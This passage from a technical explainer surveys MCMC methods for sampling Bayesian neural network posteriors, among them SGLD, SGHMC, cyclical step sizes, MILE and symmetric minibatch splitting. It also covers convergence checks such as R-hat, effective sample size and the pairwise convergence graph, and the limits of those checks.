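With a million weights, shrinking the steps by a factor of about 3.2 would bring the acceptance rate back to 62 per cent. In this ideal case, using the test therefore takes about 3.2 times as much computation to remove an error of 1 per cent.

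The test also requires the likelihood of the full training set. This adds little computation to an HMC path with thousands of full gradients. But if a sampler uses 200 of 50,000 examples per step, a test after every step would evaluate 250 times as many examples as the step itself. Finally, if a chain starts far from the bulk of the posterior, the acceptance rate can fall so low that the chain hardly moves.

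Sommer and Rügamer argue that the test is not worth the computation for neural networks, because with reasonably small steps the other two errors are usually larger. But nothing else guarantees that the samples come from the right distribution. When Izmailov and colleagues let HMC chains accept every end point, the predictions became much worse as the steps grew. A sampler without the test therefore needs another check on its step size.

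### Gradient descent with one extra term

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, turned ordinary training into a sampler by adding noise. Training usually estimates the gradient of the log posterior from a mini-batch of B examples:

ĝ(w) = ∇log p(w) + (n/B) Σᵢ ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),

where the sum runs over the mini-batch and the factor n/B scales it up to the full training set. Stochastic gradient descent then makes the update

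w ← w + (ε/2) ĝ(w).

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) makes the update

w ← w + (ε/2) ĝ(w) + √ε z,

where z is a list of d fresh Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the full gradient, this is exactly one leapfrog step of size √ε with a fresh momentum z. SGLD is thus HMC with paths of a single step, mini-batch gradients and no acceptance test.

Multiplying the noise term by √T makes the same update sample the tempered posterior, and setting T = 0 reduces it to gradient descent. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) extends this correspondence to a general family of mini-batch samplers. Its software library, posteriors, uses the same code for training and sampling, with T as a setting.

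If V is the variance of the gradient estimated from a mini-batch, each step contains mini-batch noise with variance ε²V/4 and injected noise with variance ε, so the mini-batch noise shrinks faster as the step size ε falls. Welling and Teh therefore decrease the step size towards zero, slowly enough that the sum of the steps is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Early on, the mini-batch noise dominates and the algorithm behaves like ordinary training. Later, the injected noise dominates and the algorithm samples from the posterior. Because small steps produce highly correlated draws, Welling and Teh weight each draw by its step size when they average.

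For a fixed step size and a Gaussian posterior with standard deviation σ, we can calculate the variance that the chain settles on:

σ² (1 + εV/4) / (1 − ε/4σ²).

Suppose the weight is the mean of n = 50,000 Gaussian measurements and each mini-batch has B = 100. Then V = n/(Bσ²) = 500/σ². With ε = 0.04σ², the denominator increases the variance by only 1 per cent, but the numerator multiplies it by 6, so the chain samples as if at a temperature of about 6.

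To bring the error from the mini-batches down to 5 per cent, we need ε = 0.0004σ². The chain then takes about 2σ²/ε = 5,000 steps, or ten passes over the data, to become nearly independent of where it was. Welling and Teh also conclude that, in general, a chain with steps small enough for accurate sampling needs on the order of n/B steps to cross the posterior, so it has to process the whole data set.

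Their tests did not include a neural network. On a model with two parameters and 100 data points, 10,000 passes through the data with one example per step reproduced both modes of the posterior very accurately. On a logistic regression with 32,561 examples, accuracy levelled off in less than one pass, but predictions can become good long before the chain has explored the posterior.

### Momentum needs friction

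SGLD moves in a random walk, which HMC avoids by using momentum. But if we use mini-batch gradients in HMC, each leapfrog step of size ε adds an error with variance ε²V to the momentum. These errors accumulate, so each weight's kinetic energy rises by about ε²V/2 per step and the chain drifts into regions of low probability.

*Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Chen, Fox and Guestrin, 2014) compares this to a hockey puck on ice in a random wind. The remedy is to play on asphalt, where friction stops the puck from running away. With friction γ, the updates become

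r ← (1 − γε) r + ε ĝ(w) + noise,
w ← w + ε r.

With friction, an error in the momentum is multiplied by 1 − γε at every step. If γε = 0.01, less than 1 per cent of the error is left after 500 steps. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives this geometric decay as the reason friction keeps the overall error under control.

Friction also removes momentum that the chain needs, so the algorithm adds some back as noise. The noise in each step should have a total variance of 2γε. The mini-batch already supplies ε²V, so the algorithm injects the remaining 2γε − ε²V. A variance cannot be negative, so the friction γ must be at least εV/2. With very strong friction, the momentum hardly carries over from one step to the next, and the method becomes SGLD.

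The correction is accurate only if the estimate of V is, and in a real network V is a d-by-d matrix that changes with the weights. If we ignore the mini-batch noise and inject noise with the full variance 2γε, the chain runs at a temperature of about 1 + εV/(2γ) instead of 1.

A sampler that runs too hot could make cold posteriors look better than they are. Wenzel and colleagues considered this possibility when they found the cold posterior effect, and concluded that mini-batch samplers were accurate enough for deep networks. But their result on film reviews disappeared when Izmailov and colleagues used HMC. Duffield and colleagues later sampled the same kind of network with stochastic gradient HMC and found only a very mild effect, while Gaussian approximations to the posterior showed a strong one. How much a sampler overheats therefore seems to depend on how it is run.

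### Cyclical step sizes

A single chain also has to find more than one mode. Large steps help it cross barriers but distort the distribution, and small steps do the reverse. In 2020, Ruqi Zhang and colleagues proposed to alternate between them. Each cycle of C steps starts with a large step size ε₀, which falls along half a cosine wave:

ε(t) = (ε₀/2) (1 + cos(πt/C)).

Halfway through the cycle the step size is ε₀/2, and after 90 per cent of the cycle it is about 0.024ε₀. The algorithm collects draws only near the end of each cycle, when the steps are small, and then resets the step size to ε₀ to search for another mode.

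The chain has to visit the modes one after another, so the method can't use many processors at once. The user also has to choose ε₀ and the number and length of the cycles. The chain isn't guaranteed to visit each mode in proportion to its posterior probability, because the steps that carry it between modes are the least accurate.

### Starting each chain from a trained network

Chains that start from random weights often fail. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran HMC and the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) on small regression problems and counted the chains that predicted better than a linear model. With one layer of 8 tanh units, all of them did. With three layers of 32 units, only 31 and 39 per cent of the tanh chains did so on two of the data sets, and none of the chains with rectified linear units did. Many of the failed chains got stuck almost immediately, and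 extending the burn-in to up to 100,000 steps hardly ever helped.

The deeper networks fail more often because a prior with the same variance in every layer can make the outputs explode. A random start is then likely to be in a region of very low posterior probability. Ordinary training is good at leaving such regions, so the paper proposed to train first and sample afterwards. The current recipe is:

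1. Train K networks from different random starts, as for a deep ensemble.
2. Start one chain from each trained network.
3. Discard a burn-in period, because a trained network sits near a peak of the posterior density, which is not where most of the probability lies.
4. Take M draws from each chain.
5. Pool all S = K × M sampled networks and average their predictions with equal weight.

A Gaussian example helps explain the third step. If the Gaussian has d weights, each with standard deviation 1, its density is highest at the centre, but almost every draw lies about √d from it. With 10,000 weights, that distance is about 100. A chain that starts at the peak therefore has to move outwards before its draws are typical.

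Duffield and colleagues illustrate the advantage of parallel chains with a two-dimensional posterior that has two wells. A single long chain explored one well and rarely reached the other. A deep ensemble found both wells but had no spread within them. Parallel chains found both wells and spread out within each. The chains can also run at the same time on separate processors.

However, the recipe's short chains do not correct how much weight each basin gets. If no chain leaves its basin, each basin still counts in proportion to the number of training runs that ended there, which was Wild and colleagues' objection to deep ensembles. The chains only add the spread within each basin that deep ensembles lack. In theory, long enough chains would also correct the weights.

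### Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles

The 2024 paper used NUTS for the chains, and sampling took far longer than training. The 2025 method, Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles (MILE), replaces NUTS with a sampler from physics that moves through weight space at constant speed. Its state consists of the weights w and a direction u, which is a list of d numbers with length 1. The equations are

dw = u dt,
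du = (I − uuᵀ) (∇log p(w | D) dt/(d − 1) + η dW),

where I is the identity matrix and dW is random noise. The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of a vector that points along u, so the gradient and the noise can turn the direction but never change the speed. In HMC, the object speeds up as it goes downhill. Here the path bends towards regions of high probability instead.

To see why this samples the posterior, suppose that the weights already follow the posterior density p and that all directions are equally likely. Movement along u changes the density at a point at the rate −u·∇p. The turning makes directions of increasing probability more common and directions of decreasing probability less common, which changes the density at the rate p u·∇log p. Since p ∇log p = ∇p, this rate is +u·∇p, and the two changes cancel. The factor 1/(d − 1) in the equation makes the two rates equal in size.

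This argument does not depend on the noise η, so the posterior is stationary with any amount of noise, including none. Noise is still useful because it turns the path towards unexplored regions. HMC, by contrast, has to draw a new momentum for every path.

The exact motion conserves a total energy, and the change in energy per step therefore measures the numerical error. Instead of accepting or rejecting draws, MILE adjusts the step size until the variance of this energy error, per weight, reaches a target. The program runs four phases for each chain:

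| Phase | Steps | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| I | 40,000 | Burn-in and step size |
| II | 5,000 | First estimate of the distance over which the direction changes, from the spread of the weights |
| III | 5,000 | Better estimate of that distance, from the correlation between draws |
| Sampling | 10,000 | Draws for the average |

The original microcanonical sampler starts with a step size of √d, which is much too large (74 for a network with 5,426 weights). MILE starts with the learning rate from training instead. During phase I, it lowers the target for the energy error from 0.5 to 0.1, so the chain first explores with larger steps and then samples more accurately. It keeps 1,000 or 100 networks from the last 10,000 steps.

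Each step takes two gradients on the full training set, so a chain always needs 120,000 gradients. NUTS sets the length of each path as it runs, up to a default limit of 1,024 gradients per draw. In these tests, nearly every draw came close to that limit, so 1,100 draws took about 1.1 million gradients.

Sommer and colleagues timed both on six regression data sets, using networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. The sampling times come on top of the training time:

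| Data set | Training (min) | NUTS (min) | MILE (min) | MILE time / training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.62 | 2.25 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| Bikesharing | 5.67 | 48.29 | 5.40 | 1.0 |
| Concrete | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| Energy | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| Protein | 12.37 | 152.85 | 19.50 | 1.6 |
| Yacht | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 4.0 |

On the protein data, MILE sampled almost eight times as fast as NUTS. Including training, the whole procedure took 32 minutes with MILE and 165 minutes with NUTS. On yacht, the smallest data set, MILE was slightly slower than NUTS. MILE's predictions were at least about as good as those of NUTS on all six data sets.

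These networks have only a few hundred weights each. In a test with networks of up to 5,426 weights, MILE was still seven to nine times as fast. The fixed budget also makes the running time easy to predict, and no processor has to wait for one slow chain. But every step uses the full training set, and the sampling time grew roughly with the square of the number of examples.

### Why uneven gradient noise biases the microcanonical sampler

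The microcanonical sampler tolerates any amount of noise. However, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* that the errors of mini-batch gradients can replace its noise term η dW only if they are equally strong in all directions, which they usually are not.

Suppose a network has two weights and no gradient, and the noise is three times as strong along the first axis as along the second. Only noise at right angles to a path can turn it, so the strong noise soon turns a path along the second axis, while a path along the first axis is exposed only to the weak noise and tends to continue. The rate of turning depends on the noise variance, which is nine times as large along the first axis, so the chain becomes nine times as likely to head along that axis as along the second. All directions should be equally likely,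 so the draws no longer follow the posterior.

The remedy is to rescale the weights to even out the noise. With the full covariance matrix of the gradient noise, we could do this exactly at any given point, but for a network with 11.2 million weights, that matrix would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. The preconditioned version, pSMILE, therefore estimates only the standard deviation of each weight's gradient, using a moving average in which the latest mini-batch counts for 1 per cent. A weight with ten times the gradient noise then moves a tenth as far.

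Sommer, Diao and colleagues measured the bias on artificial posteriors with ten variables. Their measure is the squared error in the mean of w², divided by the variance of w². These are the results for a Gaussian that is much wider in some directions than in others:

| Gradient noise | Microcanonical, no rescaling | SGLD | Stochastic gradient HMC | Microcanonical, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
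| Even | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.006 |
| Uneven | 0.245 | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.038 |
| Uneven and correlated | 0.502 | 0.189 | 0.235 | 0.055 |
| Also varying with position | 0.157 | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.093 |

For a Gaussian weight with mean zero, a bias of 0.245 corresponds to an error of about 70 per cent in the variance, and 0.038 to about 28 per cent. Rescaling therefore removes much of the bias but far from all of it. The sampler with full gradients had a bias of only 0.0001. On a second, banana-shaped artificial posterior, the rescaled sampler was hardly better than SGLD when the noise was correlated.

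With a fixed step size, both microcanonical versions diverged on an image network with 428,000 weights. The full pSMILE method therefore tracks the usual size of the energy error and fits a gamma distribution to it. If a step's error exceeds the distribution's 98th percentile, the sampler returns to the previous weights and sets the momentum to zero. Performance collapsed without this limit. The sampler also lowers the step size by 2 per cent after an unusually large error and raises it by 2 per cent after an unusually small one.

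This rule resembles an acceptance test, but it does not guarantee that the samples follow the right distribution. It prevents severe failures but adds some bias, and the paper acknowledges that an approximation bias remains.

The complete method ran on image networks with 11.2 and 22 million weights and on a small language model with 10.8 million. Its main practical advantage was working with a wide range of settings. On the language model, it improved on the trained starting networks across a 10,000-fold range of initial step sizes, while stochastic gradient HMC failed badly when the step size was wrong. On the smaller image network, cyclical SGLD predicted about as well as the complete method.

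The paper also tested how much computation mini-batches save. On three small regression problems, the rescaled sampler (still with a fixed step size) predicted worse than MILE when both took the same number of steps. It came close to MILE only when it made as many passes over the data, as we might expect from Welling and Teh's argument. Mini-batches make each step take less computation and allow sampling when full gradients are impractical to compute, but they don't necessarily reduce the total computation needed for a given accuracy.

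### Going through the mini-batches forwards and backwards

Changing the order of the batches also reduces mini-batch bias. *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024) divides the training set at random into m mini-batches. Its sampler uses them in order from 1 to m and then from m back to 1, with momentum and friction as before.

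Over the 2m steps, the sampler uses batch j at step j and again at step 2m + 1 − j. Every batch therefore has the same average position, m + ½, which cancels the largest part of the error. Paulin and colleagues prove that the remaining bias is proportional to the square of the step size, so halving the step size cuts the bias to a quarter, compared with half for independently drawn mini-batches.

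The backward sweep may matter less in practice, although the version with a proof includes it. In a test on a one-dimensional Gaussian, a sampler that used every example once per pass without the backward sweep had a similarly small bias.

That proof assumes a posterior with a single mode and a log density that curves downwards everywhere, which no neural network has. Paulin and colleagues therefore change the target. They average the weights over the last stage of training to get a centre w*, and then sample from a density proportional to

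p(w | D) exp(−|w − w*|² / 2ρ²), with ρ = 1/√50 ≈ 0.14.

They also confine each weight to within 6ρ of its centre. This localised posterior is much easier to sample because the log density curves far less sharply near trained weights than at random ones.

In a network with 73 million weights, the prior had a standard deviation of 1, but a weight that the data do not constrain at all would have a standard deviation of 0.14 under the localised posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights in their large networks had about the same spread under the full posterior as under the prior, so the localised posterior could be much narrower than the full one. The networks sampled from the localised posterior also used batch normalisation, which leaves the likelihood without a single well-defined value. The draws are therefore best understood as an approximation around each trained network,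 even if the sampler is very accurate.

Paulin and colleagues trained the smaller networks for 20 passes over the data and sampled for 40, discarding the first 10. They trained the 73-million-weight network for 30 passes and sampled for 60. All experiments on the smaller networks ran on a single graphics card. The localised chains predicted better than stochastic gradient HMC and its cyclical version with the same number of passes. But those two methods targeted the whole posterior, so the comparison does not show whether the improvement came from the sampler or from the easier target.

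### Sampling part of a language model

Large language models have billions of weights, so storing many copies of a model takes a lot of memory. One solution is to keep most of the trained weights fixed and sample only the rest. Duffield and colleagues did this with Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion weights. They sampled 218 million weights, all in the last attention layer, with ten parallel chains of stochastic gradient HMC. Ten versions of this layer contain 2.2 billion numbers, compared with 80 billion for ten complete models.

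Duffield and colleagues trained the chains on science textbooks, then had the model complete 100 scientific statements in English and in Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks. Disagreement between the ten sampled versions of the model distinguished the two languages better than total uncertainty did. A single long chain gave no such benefit, probably because it stayed in one mode.

An adapter is an even smaller part to sample. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Duffield and colleagues used a Laplace approximation in their adapter experiment, on Llama 2, and used MCMC only in their Llama 3 experiment. Sommer and Rügamer nevertheless cite the paper as an example of successful sampling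 with adapters.

Sampling part of a model also underestimates the uncertainty if the sampled weights depend on the fixed ones. In Neal's example of two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.98, each has a standard deviation of 1, but fixing one reduces the other's standard deviation to 0.2. The method gives the posterior for the chosen layer assuming that all the other weights are exactly right.

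### The cost of sampling compared with training

Sommer and Rügamer claim that sampling now takes roughly as long as training once each chain has a good starting point, whereas with older methods and software it took 10 or 100 times as long. The figures above broadly support them. MILE needed between 1.0 and 4.0 times the training time on the six regression problems, and Paulin and colleagues used twice as many passes for sampling as for training.

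The claim is about the compute for each chain relative to the training run that produced its starting point. If sampling takes twice as much compute as training, ten chains take 10 × (1 + 2) = 30 times as much compute as training a single network. The fair comparison is with a deep ensemble of ten networks, and the recipe takes three times as much compute as the ensemble.

More importantly, the running times depend on how long researchers chose to run the chains. MILE stops after 60,000 steps, whether or not the chain has explored the posterior. Each of the 2021 HMC chains made about 20 million passes over its data, about 340,000 times as many as the chains on the 73-million-weight network, and Izmailov and colleagues still could not be sure they had found most of the posterior probability. The new methods are faster partly because their samplers are better and partly because they explore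 only the area around each trained network.

Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for networks of this size, and they describe sampling as an approximate method. They argue that it predicts better than the alternatives for a similar amount of computing. This is a weaker claim than having sampled the posterior, but it is the one many users care about.

They see the computation needed to use the sampled networks as the larger obstacle. Averaging over 10 chains with 1,000 draws each requires 10,000 network evaluations for every new input. Even when ten processor cores share the work, this takes about 1,000 times as long as evaluating a single network. For a model that makes millions of predictions, prediction can easily require more computation than both training and sampling.

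## Checking whether the chains have covered the posterior

A sampler returns a set of networks whether or not its chains have explored the posterior. Before averaging these networks, we check whether the chains still depend on their starting points and whether they have missed any region that would change the predictions. These checks can reveal a failed run, but passing them doesn't prove that the chains have covered the posterior. The results are harder to interpret for neural networks than for most other models, because many of the modes in weight space are copies of one another.

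### Equivalent copies of a network

We can reorder the hidden units of a layer, or reverse the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit, without changing the function the network computes. A layer with h tanh units has h! orderings and 2ʰ combinations of signs.

For h = 16, this gives 1.4 × 10¹⁸ copies, and a network with three such layers has the cube of that, about 2.6 × 10⁵⁴. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues give a figure of 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ for a single layer of 128 units in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*.

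All copies of a network have the same likelihood. They also have the same prior density if the prior is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and equal variances. The posterior therefore consists of C identical pieces, where C is the number of copies. If R is a region of weight space that contains one copy of each network, then

p(y′ | x′, D) = C ∫_R p(y′ | x′, w) p(w | D) dw,

apart from a negligible set of borderline cases. Since R holds 1/C of the posterior probability, the right-hand side is just the average over R, so it is enough to explore R. We don't even have to keep the chain inside R, because it makes no difference which copy of a network we draw.

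The predictions do change if a chain misses weights that give a different function. If a chain in the one-weight example never visited w = 0 or w = −1, its average output at x = 3 would be 0.996 instead of 0.72.

Networks with rectified linear units have another symmetry. We can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. A Gaussian prior gives these versions different densities. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, a pair of weights equal to 10 and 0.1 has a log density 49 lower than a pair equal to 1 and 1, although both pairs have the same product.

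Copies need not be separate modes, as Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. If a network of rectified linear units has a spare unit whose weights are all zero, we can multiply the weights of a working unit by √a and give the spare unit the original weights times √(1 − a). Together the two units contribute a + (1 − a) = 1 times the original output, and the sum of the squared weights is also unchanged. As a falls from 1 to 0, the two units swap places without any drop in posterior density.

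A network with more units than it needs can therefore have fewer barriers than the number of copies suggests. Sommer and colleagues saw this in a seven-layer network, where the sampled weights formed separate clusters in the first layer, spread out and merged in deeper layers, and concentrated again in the last. They conclude that we may need only enough chains to cover the few distinct modes of the early layers.

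### How many chains it takes to find every function

Wiese and colleagues estimate the number of chains needed to find every mode with a different function, ignoring copies. Suppose there are three such modes, and a new chain ends up in them with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃. The expected number of chains until every mode has at least one is

E = 1/π₁ + 1/π₂ + 1/π₃ − 1/(π₁ + π₂) − 1/(π₁ + π₃) − 1/(π₂ + π₃) + 1.

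With probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, the expected number of chains needed, E, is about 13. By Markov's inequality, the probability of needing G or more chains is at most E/G. Wiese and colleagues used 1,274 chains to make this bound about 1 per cent.

The bound is very cautious. The probability that G chains all miss the rarest mode is 0.92ᴳ, which falls below 1 per cent at 56 chains, and with that many chains the other two modes are almost certain to have at least one each. More importantly, nobody knows how many modes a real network has or how probable each one is. Wiese and colleagues assume there are few because deep ensembles and even single-mode approximations predict well.

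The test networks had three hidden layers of 16 tanh units. On all but one data set, one draw from each of the 1,274 chains gave a log predictive density at least as good as both 1,274 draws from a single chain and an ensemble of ten networks did.

Even if the chains find every mode, they may give the modes the wrong weights, as deep ensembles can.

### Trace plots and burn-in

The simplest check is a trace plot, which shows some quantity at every step of the chain. After burn-in, the trace should fluctuate around a stable level. A steady rise or fall means the chain is still moving away from its starting point, and a perfectly flat line means it is stuck.

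We can plot individual weights in weight space, or work in function space and plot the probability that each sampled network assigns to some class for a held-out photograph, or its log predictive density on a test set. Predictions often settle while some weights are still drifting. Sommer and colleagues fitted straight lines to the paths of their chains and found the strongest trends in the deeper layers.

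To choose the length of the burn-in, Izmailov and colleagues discarded increasing numbers of draws from the start of each of their three HMC chains, each time averaging the predictions of the next 100 draws from each chain. On the IMDB film reviews, the quality of the predictions showed no trend, so discarding 10 draws would have been enough. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it rose slowly and levelled off after about 50 draws. They discarded 50 on both. This checks the chains only in function space, and a chain trapped in one region could pass.

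### Comparing chains with R-hat

If several chains start far apart and have all reached the posterior, we should not be able to tell them apart. Gelman and Rubin turned this idea into a number, R-hat, in 1992. Choose a quantity, such as one weight or one predicted probability, and record it for M draws from each of K chains. Let W be the average of the K variances within the chains, and B the variance of the K chain means. Then

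R̂ = √((M − 1)/M + B/W).

If the chains have similar means, B is close to zero and R̂ is close to 1. If they have settled in different places, B is large compared with W. Newer versions of R̂ also split each chain in half and compare the halves, which can reveal that a chain is still drifting.

The traditional cut-off for R̂ is 1.1, but Papamarkou and colleagues report that later work recommends 1.01 and at least four chains. If two long chains have the same variance, their averages differ by 0.65 standard deviations at an R̂ of 1.1 and by 0.2 at 1.01.

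Symmetric copies make R̂ misleading when it is computed on weights. Suppose one chain samples a tanh unit whose input weight is near 1, a second chain samples the copy with the opposite signs, and the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each chain. The variance of the two chain means is about 2 and the within-chain variance W is 0.01, so R̂ is about 14. But the two chains make the same predictions, so R̂ for any predicted probability is close to 1.

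R-hat can also make the chains look better mixed than they are. Sommer and colleagues warn against averaging it over all the weights of a network, because the variance within chains is much larger in the deeper layers. If the means of two chains differ by 1, R-hat is 3.7 for a weight with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each chain, but only 1.06 for one with a standard deviation of 2. Thousands of low values can therefore hide a few badly mixed first-layer weights in the average, so Sommer and colleagues recommend checking each layer separately.

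### Effective sample size

Chains can agree with one another and still contain little information, because successive draws are similar. If ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart, the effective sample size of a chain of M draws is

M / (1 + 2 Σₜ ρₜ).

If the correlation between draws is 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two, and so on, the correlations sum to 9, and 1,000 draws estimate the mean about as precisely as 53 independent ones. The effective sample size also depends on which quantity is being estimated. A weight that moves slowly along a ridge of equivalent networks has a small effective sample size, while the predictions may have a large one.

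Papamarkou and colleagues calculated both checks in weight space for four tiny classifiers, using versions that combine all the weights into one number. They ran ten HMC chains per data set and kept 100,000 draws from each. The accuracy is the average over the ten chains, each of which made its own predictions:

| Data set | Weights | R-hat | Effective sample size per chain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
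| Noisy XOR | 9 | 13.87 | 25,448 | 74.8% |
| Diabetes | 27 | 1.0001 | 718 | 80.4% |
| Penguins | 29 | 1.61 | 3,127 | 100% |
| Hawks | 29 | 1.44 | 1,838 | 98.0% |

The diabetes chains easily passed the R-hat check but had the smallest effective sample size. The noisy XOR chains had the largest effective sample size but by far the worst R-hat, because each chain moved freely but stayed within its own region. Effective sample size measures how well a chain has explored the regions it visited, so it can be large even when the chain has missed other regions.

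The penguin chains failed the R-hat check but still classified every test case correctly, so their disagreement did no visible harm. On the noisy XOR data, the disagreement probably mattered. These data consist of four equally large clusters, so a network that classifies only three of them correctly has an accuracy of 75 per cent. When Papamarkou and colleagues let ten chains exchange positions, the accuracy rose to 87.6 per cent, although R-hat was still 2.29. The earlier chains had apparently missed functions that predict better, not merely copies of the functions they had already found.

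### The checks on the 2021 HMC run

Izmailov and colleagues calculated R-hat for every class probability on the test sets and for every weight. About 91 per cent of the class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on IMDB had an R-hat below 1.1. Most weights also had a small R-hat, but some had a very large one, so the chains were sampling from different distributions in weight space.

Their plots of the posterior density suggest the same. The density looked more regular and symmetric on a plane through draws from three separate chains than on a plane through three draws from a single chain. Yet with the total computation fixed, predictions from two or three chains were only slightly better than those from one long chain.

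They conclude that the posterior has large connected regions whose networks make varied predictions, and that a single chain can explore such a region well. This is plausible, but 1.1 is the lenient cut-off, and 9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 probabilities exceeded it.

### Bushnaq's objection

About four years later, Lucius Bushnaq argued in an online essay, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, that the chains had not covered the posterior properly. The posterior is a distribution over weights, and according to Bushnaq, simple functions take up exponentially more of weight space than complex ones, which is why neural networks generalise well. A correct sampler must visit each basin in proportion to its posterior probability, which depends on the basin's volume as well as the posterior density inside it.

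Good mixing in function space does not show that the chains have covered the posterior, because they could agree on their predictions while all spending too much time in small basins. Bushnaq starts from the claim that the HMC average generalised worse than ordinary training, which would be very surprising if it were the average over the true posterior. He suspects that the HMC chains jumped rapidly from basin to basin and gave too much weight to small ones, whose networks generalise poorly. He cites the large R-hat values in weight space as evidence.

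That claim is wrong for ordinary test data. On CIFAR-10, the similar data set CIFAR-100 and IMDB, the HMC average of Izmailov and colleagues had higher accuracy and log predictive density than a single trained network or an ensemble of 50. It did worse than ordinary training only on artificially corrupted photographs. The proof that the posterior average is the best forecast assumes that test data come from the same process as the training data, so doing worse on corrupted photographs does not show that the sampler failed.

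The mechanism that Bushnaq proposes is also unlikely. Suppose that one basin has 90 per cent of the posterior probability and another has 10 per cent. If a chain in the large basin moves to the small one with probability 0.01 per draw, detailed balance requires the reverse move to have probability 0.09. A chain that jumps often therefore spends the right share of its time in each basin. The basins are more likely to get the wrong weights when chains jump too rarely, because the weights then depend on where the chains started.

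Large R-hat values in weight space also don't show whether the chains have covered the posterior, because chains in different copies of the same networks would produce them even if every function had exactly the right probability.

The objection's general point is still correct, because R-hat compares chains with one another and not with the posterior. Agreement in function space therefore cannot show that the chains sample each basin in proportion to its posterior probability, and neither can agreement in weight space. If all the chains had started in the same basin and missed a larger one, R-hat would be close to 1 for every weight.

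### Checks for chains in different modes

We expect chains that start from separately trained networks to end up in different modes, but under ordinary R-hat this counts as a failure. Sommer and colleagues found large differences between the predictions of individual chains even in a well-calibrated model, and argue that a model should not fail a check because of these differences.

They propose to check each chain on its own. Chainwise R-hat cuts a single chain into four parts of equal length and compares them as if they were separate chains. In their tests, models that predicted well had values close to or below 1.1. In function space, they plot how the log predictive density of the average over a chain's first draws changes as more draws are added, and check whether the curve levels off. A chain whose curve stays far below the others has probably failed, so we can stop it early and use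 the processor for a new one.

These checks show whether a chain has settled within its own region, but they cannot show how much weight each region should get in the average.

In *The MCMC convergence graph*, Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) calculate R-hat for every pair of chains and link two chains if the value is below a cut-off, by default 1.05. Chains that have explored the same mode form a connected group, and a chain without links has either found a mode of its own or failed to mix.

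One of their examples, a model of how a drug spreads through the body, resembles a network with two interchangeable hidden units. Its two compartments can swap roles without changing the predicted concentrations in the blood. Ordinary R-hat for the exchange rates between compartments was between 8 and 18, which would normally lead a statistician to reject the run. The graph showed one group of three chains and one of five, and no pair within a group had an R-hat above 1.007. The two groups had the same rates, but with the compartments swapped.

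For every mode to have at least two chains, we need at least twice as many chains as modes, and in practice many more. If eight chains fall at random into four equally likely modes, on average about one chain will be alone in its mode. With 20 chains, the average falls to 0.08.

Gu and colleagues applied the graph to models with only a few parameters. If we used it on the weights of a network with 10¹⁸ separate copies, practically every chain would be isolated, so a graph based on predictions would make more sense.

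They stress that the share of chains in a group is not the posterior probability of its mode. In one test, the target had two equally probable modes, but the eight chains split five to three. As a practical alternative, they suggest stacking, which chooses weights for the groups that make the combined predictions as accurate as possible. Stacking may improve the predictions, but the result no longer estimates the posterior average.

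### Why every check can approve a wrong simulation

Brown (2026) proves in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* that the problem is not limited to R-hat. The proof concerns a version of the Metropolis algorithm that draws every proposal from one fixed distribution, wherever the chain is.

A check that uses only the draws can pass even when the chains have missed half of the posterior probability. Suppose that a region contains half of the probability, but each proposal has only a one-in-a-billion chance of landing there. Now imagine a second posterior that has almost no probability in that region but is the same everywhere else, up to a constant factor. If we simulate both with the same random numbers, the two runs are identical until a proposal lands in the region. With four chains of 10,000 draws, the chance of that is 0.004 per cent. A check that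 passes the second run, which is accurate, will therefore almost always pass the first run too, although it has missed the region.

The reasoning behind Brown's theorem also applies to HMC, although the theorem itself does not cover it. An HMC path depends only on the posterior density and its gradient at the points it passes through. If no chain enters a region, changing the posterior there would not have changed any of the draws.

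The alternative is to calculate in advance how long a run must be. Brown shows that, for his algorithm, the logarithm of the required number of steps is about equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to the proposal distribution. If both are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and their means differ by 1 for every weight, a chain over d weights needs about exp(d/2) steps, which is 5 × 10²¹ for 100 weights.

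### What mathematicians can prove

Fast convergence is easiest to prove when the posterior is log-concave, meaning that the log density never curves upwards. Such a density has no separate peaks, and several MCMC methods can sample it in a number of steps that grows as a modest power of the number of weights. The posterior of a neural network is not log-concave. *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) gives a way to sample some of these posteriors using only log-concave densities.

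Their networks have one hidden layer. Hidden unit k receives the weighted sum wₖ·xᵢ from training example i and passes it through a smooth function ψ, such as tanh. For each pair of example and unit, they introduce an extra random number

ξᵢₖ = wₖ·xᵢ + Gaussian noise with variance 1/λ.
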